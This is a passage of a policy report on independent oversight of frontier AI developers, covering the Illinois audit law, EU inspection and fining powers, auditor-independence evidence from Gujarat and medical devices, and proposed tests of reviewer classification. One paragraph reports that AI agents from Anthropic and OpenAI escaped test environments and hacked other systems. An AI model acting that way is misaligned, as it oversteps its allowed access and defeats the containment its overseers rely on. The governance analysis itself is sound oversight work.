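Most outside checks on AI developers still require the developer's consent. Four companies took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and any of them could have withdrawn partway through for any reason. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

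Illinois will be the first US state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. Under a law signed in July 2026, the audits must take place every year from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Their effect on classification depends on what the auditors examine. If they only confirm that a company followed its own procedures, they will not catch a badly placed threshold.

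The European Commission has the strongest powers. The Next Web reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself and restrict their sale. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the Commission can also classify models, a body outside the developer can both set the class and enforce it.

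The fines alone may not change a company's incentives much. A developer with yearly sales of $50 billion could be fined at most $1.5 billion. If it had a 20% chance of being caught, its expected loss would be $300 million, far less than the $5 billion cost of pausing in the earlier example. Losing access to the European market could cost much more.

The Commission may soon test these powers. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both companies disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the law exempts research, which would put such testing out of the Commission's reach. If they are right, the EU's legal powers would be weakest before release, when embedded evaluators are most useful.

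### Testing whether outsiders classify better

The best evidence that a reviewer's incentives matter comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) changed this for about half of several hundred plants, chosen at random. They assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

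Regulators could assign and pay AI evaluators in the same way. Rechecking their work would be harder than remeasuring a chimney's emissions, because two competent teams may disagree about a model and both have good reasons.

Medical devices provide weaker evidence. Of the devices that reached the EU market first, where makers pay notified bodies, 27% later had safety alerts or recalls, compared with 14% of those that reached the US market first (Hwang, Sokolov, Franklin and colleagues, 2016, *Comparison of rates of safety issues and reporting of trial outcomes for medical devices*). But the US also required more clinical evidence for many of these devices, so the difference may have little to do with who made the decision.

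For AI, the simplest thing to record is how often independent reviewers would change a class. In both its May and November reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's rating of the risk from automated research but disputed part of Anthropic's argument for it. Two reviews are far too few to show a pattern, and METR had read Anthropic's conclusion before reaching its own.

A better test would give the developer and the reviewers the same evidence and have each record a class before seeing the other's. Anthropic rates four threats in each Risk Report and publishes two to four reports a year, which would allow 8 to 16 comparisons. Even if the reviewers agreed with all of the first 20 ratings, the long-run disagreement rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

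To learn whether the reviewers were right when they disagreed with the developer, researchers would have to follow the models afterwards, using stronger tests and incident records. If reviewers mostly raised classes, and the models they moved up later proved more dangerous than the developer had thought, there would be a strong case for letting reviewers decide. If reviewers raised and lowered classes about equally often, and later evidence supported the developer as often as the reviewers, it would make more sense to leave the decision with the developer and bring in reviewers only for close calls.
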